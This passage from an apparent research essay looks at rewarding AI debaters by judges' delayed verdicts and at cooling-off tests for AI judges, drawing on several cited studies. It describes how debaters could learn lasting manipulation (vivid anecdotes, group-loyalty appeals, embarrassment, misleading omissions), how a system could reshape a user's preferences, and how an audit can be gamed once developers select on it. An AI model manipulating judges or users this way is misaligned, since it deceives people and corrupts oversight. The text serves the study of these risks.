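| Sided with the debater immediately | 60% | 66% |
| Sided with the debater after four weeks | 54% | 54% |
| Immediate advantage over 50% | 10 points | 16 points |
| Advantage after four weeks | 4 points | 4 points |
| Share of the advantage left | 40% | 25% |

Training raised the debater's immediate success by 6 points but had no detectable effect on its success four weeks later. The newer version therefore lost 6 points more than the older one over those four weeks. If about a quarter of the judges changed their verdicts, the margin of error on this extra loss would be about 3 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The four-week comparison has a similar margin of error, so training could still have produced a small lasting gain.

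The estimate of the share left is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 60% for the older version. The missing judges add more uncertainty. If they had given the same immediate verdicts as the others and then split evenly in their later verdicts, the older version's later advantage among all 3,000 judges would be 2.8 points. If they had all kept their immediate verdicts, it would be 5.8 points.

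A growing gap between immediate and delayed success would be a good reason to read the transcripts and look for new tricks. It would not prove that the debater had become manipulative, because judges can also forget sound arguments. Showing a random half of the returning judges a neutral summary of the debate would help distinguish the two explanations.

The audit also becomes less trustworthy if developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on it, because the audit then works as a reward. Choosing between a handful of versions optimizes for the audit score much less strongly than training directly on it, but the effect would build up over many rounds.

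### Learning to persuade durably

The main objection to rewarding delayed verdicts is that a debater would learn to make verdicts last by any means that works, whether or not its position is correct. It might tell a vivid story about one night-shift worker because judges will remember it. It might encourage judges to tell their friends how they voted, so that changing sides becomes embarrassing. It might present opposition to the charge as what people with the judge's politics believe.

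Training AI debaters on delayed verdicts could create a worse problem than the one it was meant to solve. Penalizing tricks that fade could leave lasting tricks as the most effective way to win. A judge will recover within weeks from a trick that fades, but may not recover from a lasting one.

In one experiment on an AI model, a reward for lasting changes of mind would have favoured the more harmful persuasion technique. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), researchers put pressure on GPT-4o for ten turns after it had made a correct clinical decision. Simply disagreeing with the model changed its answer most often (22.7%), but it usually soon returned to its original answer. Insisting on a particular wrong answer changed its mind less often but for longer, and left the lowest final accuracy of any kind of pressure (84.1%).

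Most training methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead write the reward as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, and allow the AI system's actions to change θ.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who sincerely values each further exposure at +100. If the system tries to maximise the total of Bob's ratings over more than two steps, its best policy is to produce this approval by continuing to show him conspiracy theories.

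Let θ₀ be the judge's state of mind before a debate, θ₁ just after it and θ₂ a month later. An immediate verdict depends on θ₁ and a delayed verdict on θ₂, and the debater can influence both. Scoring the debate by θ₀ would avoid rewarding the debater for changing the judge's mind, but it would preserve any mistakes the judge started with.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. They also find that a system that pursues people's changing preferences over a long enough period nearly always has an incentive to influence them. A shorter period can create other incentives to influence them. Moving the verdict from today to next month would therefore change which kinds of influence are rewarded without removing the incentive to influence people.

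Defenders of delayed rewards could reply that the opponent in a debate can warn the judge about a manipulative story or an appeal to group loyalty. This should help, but much of the effect of loyalty and embarrassment comes after the debate, when the opponent can no longer speak. If the sleeper effect occurs in debates, the warning may also fade before the story does. And for an opponent trained on the same reward, telling a moving story of its own may be easier than warning the judge.

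A better reply is that false claims are more likely to be discovered in a month than in fifteen minutes, as when the BITE participant learned that the workplace policy was gone. But the extra time protects judges only if they come across the relevant facts. A debater could avoid claims that anyone is likely to check and rely instead on omissions, as the dishwasher assistant did, or on appeals to values that no fact can refute.

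Developers could also require more than an unchanged verdict. For instance, a debater might score only if its judges later respond more to strong counterarguments than to weak ones. The debater would then gain less from simply making judges stubborn. However, it could learn which counterarguments to expect and give judges a ready answer to each, and the test would need even more judges than an ordinary delayed verdict.

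Another option is to use the delayed verdict only as a penalty, by rewarding the debater for an immediate win and withdrawing the reward if the judge later changes sides. But the debater would still earn more reward by making judges reluctant to reconsider. None of these options fully resolves the objection, so it seems wiser to use delayed verdicts only for audits until someone has tested what debaters learn from them.

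### A cooling-off period for an AI judge

Waiting has no effect on an AI judge without a memory, because a new conversation erases the debate. The nearest equivalent is to fill the same conversation with unrelated material and then ask for the verdict again. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) did this with three small language models. Each model chose between two opposing claims on a controversial subject, such as whether governments should do more to protect online privacy. It then read an argument for the other claim, written using one of five persuasion techniques, and chose again. After eight unrelated questions and answers, it chose a third time. The table compares these trials with trials that used no persuasion technique.

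| | GPT-4.1 nano | Mistral NeMo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed and stayed changed, no technique | 52% | 33% | 87% |
| Changed and stayed changed, five techniques | 63–69% | 42–46% | 66–81% |
| Changed and then went back, no technique | 29% | 6% | 1% |
| Changed and then went back, five techniques | 21–24% | 3–7% | 0–1% |

Most changes of position lasted through the eight exchanges, but many had little to do with persuasion. GPT-4.1 nano changed its answer in about 80% of trials with no persuasion technique. Compared with trials without a technique, the techniques raised the share of lasting changes by 12 to 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 nano and 9 to 13 for the Mistral model, and lowered it for the Llama model. Larger and newer models may hold steadier positions. The models could still see the argument and their own earlier answers, so a lasting change may only mean that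 the model repeated itself.

Some influences weaken within a conversation. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' replies in two kinds of conversation with a simulated user. In one, the user gradually opened up about a painful subject and then returned to everyday matters. In the other, the user discussed only everyday matters. The researchers scored the replies for behaviours such as empathy and agreement, and found 38 differences at the most personal point. After four everyday turns, 30 were still detectable, and the median difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

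How quickly the influence shrank depended on the model, with estimates of the share that remained ranging from 38% for Phi-4 to 78% for Qwen3-32B. In one conversation, a user mentioned panic attacks and later needed only to find the instructions for a project. GPT-5.6 Sol still advised them to stop if searching brought on another attack. Remembering the earlier mention may be helpful in such a case, so a shrinking influence is not always an improvement.

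Kwok and colleagues' results suggest measuring an AI judge's cooling-off period in turns or words instead of days, though they studied personal disclosures rather than arguments and did not test whether the effects carried over to separate conversations. A researcher could hide the judge's earlier verdict, ask for a new one after 0, 4, 16 and 64 unrelated exchanges, and give the same exchanges to a copy of the judge that had seen no debate, as a control.

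This would show how long a debate influences that particular judge, but there is little reason to expect human judges to follow the same pattern. The AI judge still has the debate in its context, along with other text, while a person has forgotten much of it and may have been thinking about the rest. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes a different test that keeps pressure on an AI judge for ten turns. That measures how well a verdict resists continued persuasion, not whether it lasts after the persuasion stops.

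Developers could imitate human forgetting more closely by having the AI judge write short notes on the debate, then deleting the transcript and asking the judge for a new verdict based on the notes alone. The notes would lose most of the original phrasing but might keep the winner's framing of the question. They would be less likely to keep that framing if a second model wrote them without knowing the first verdict.
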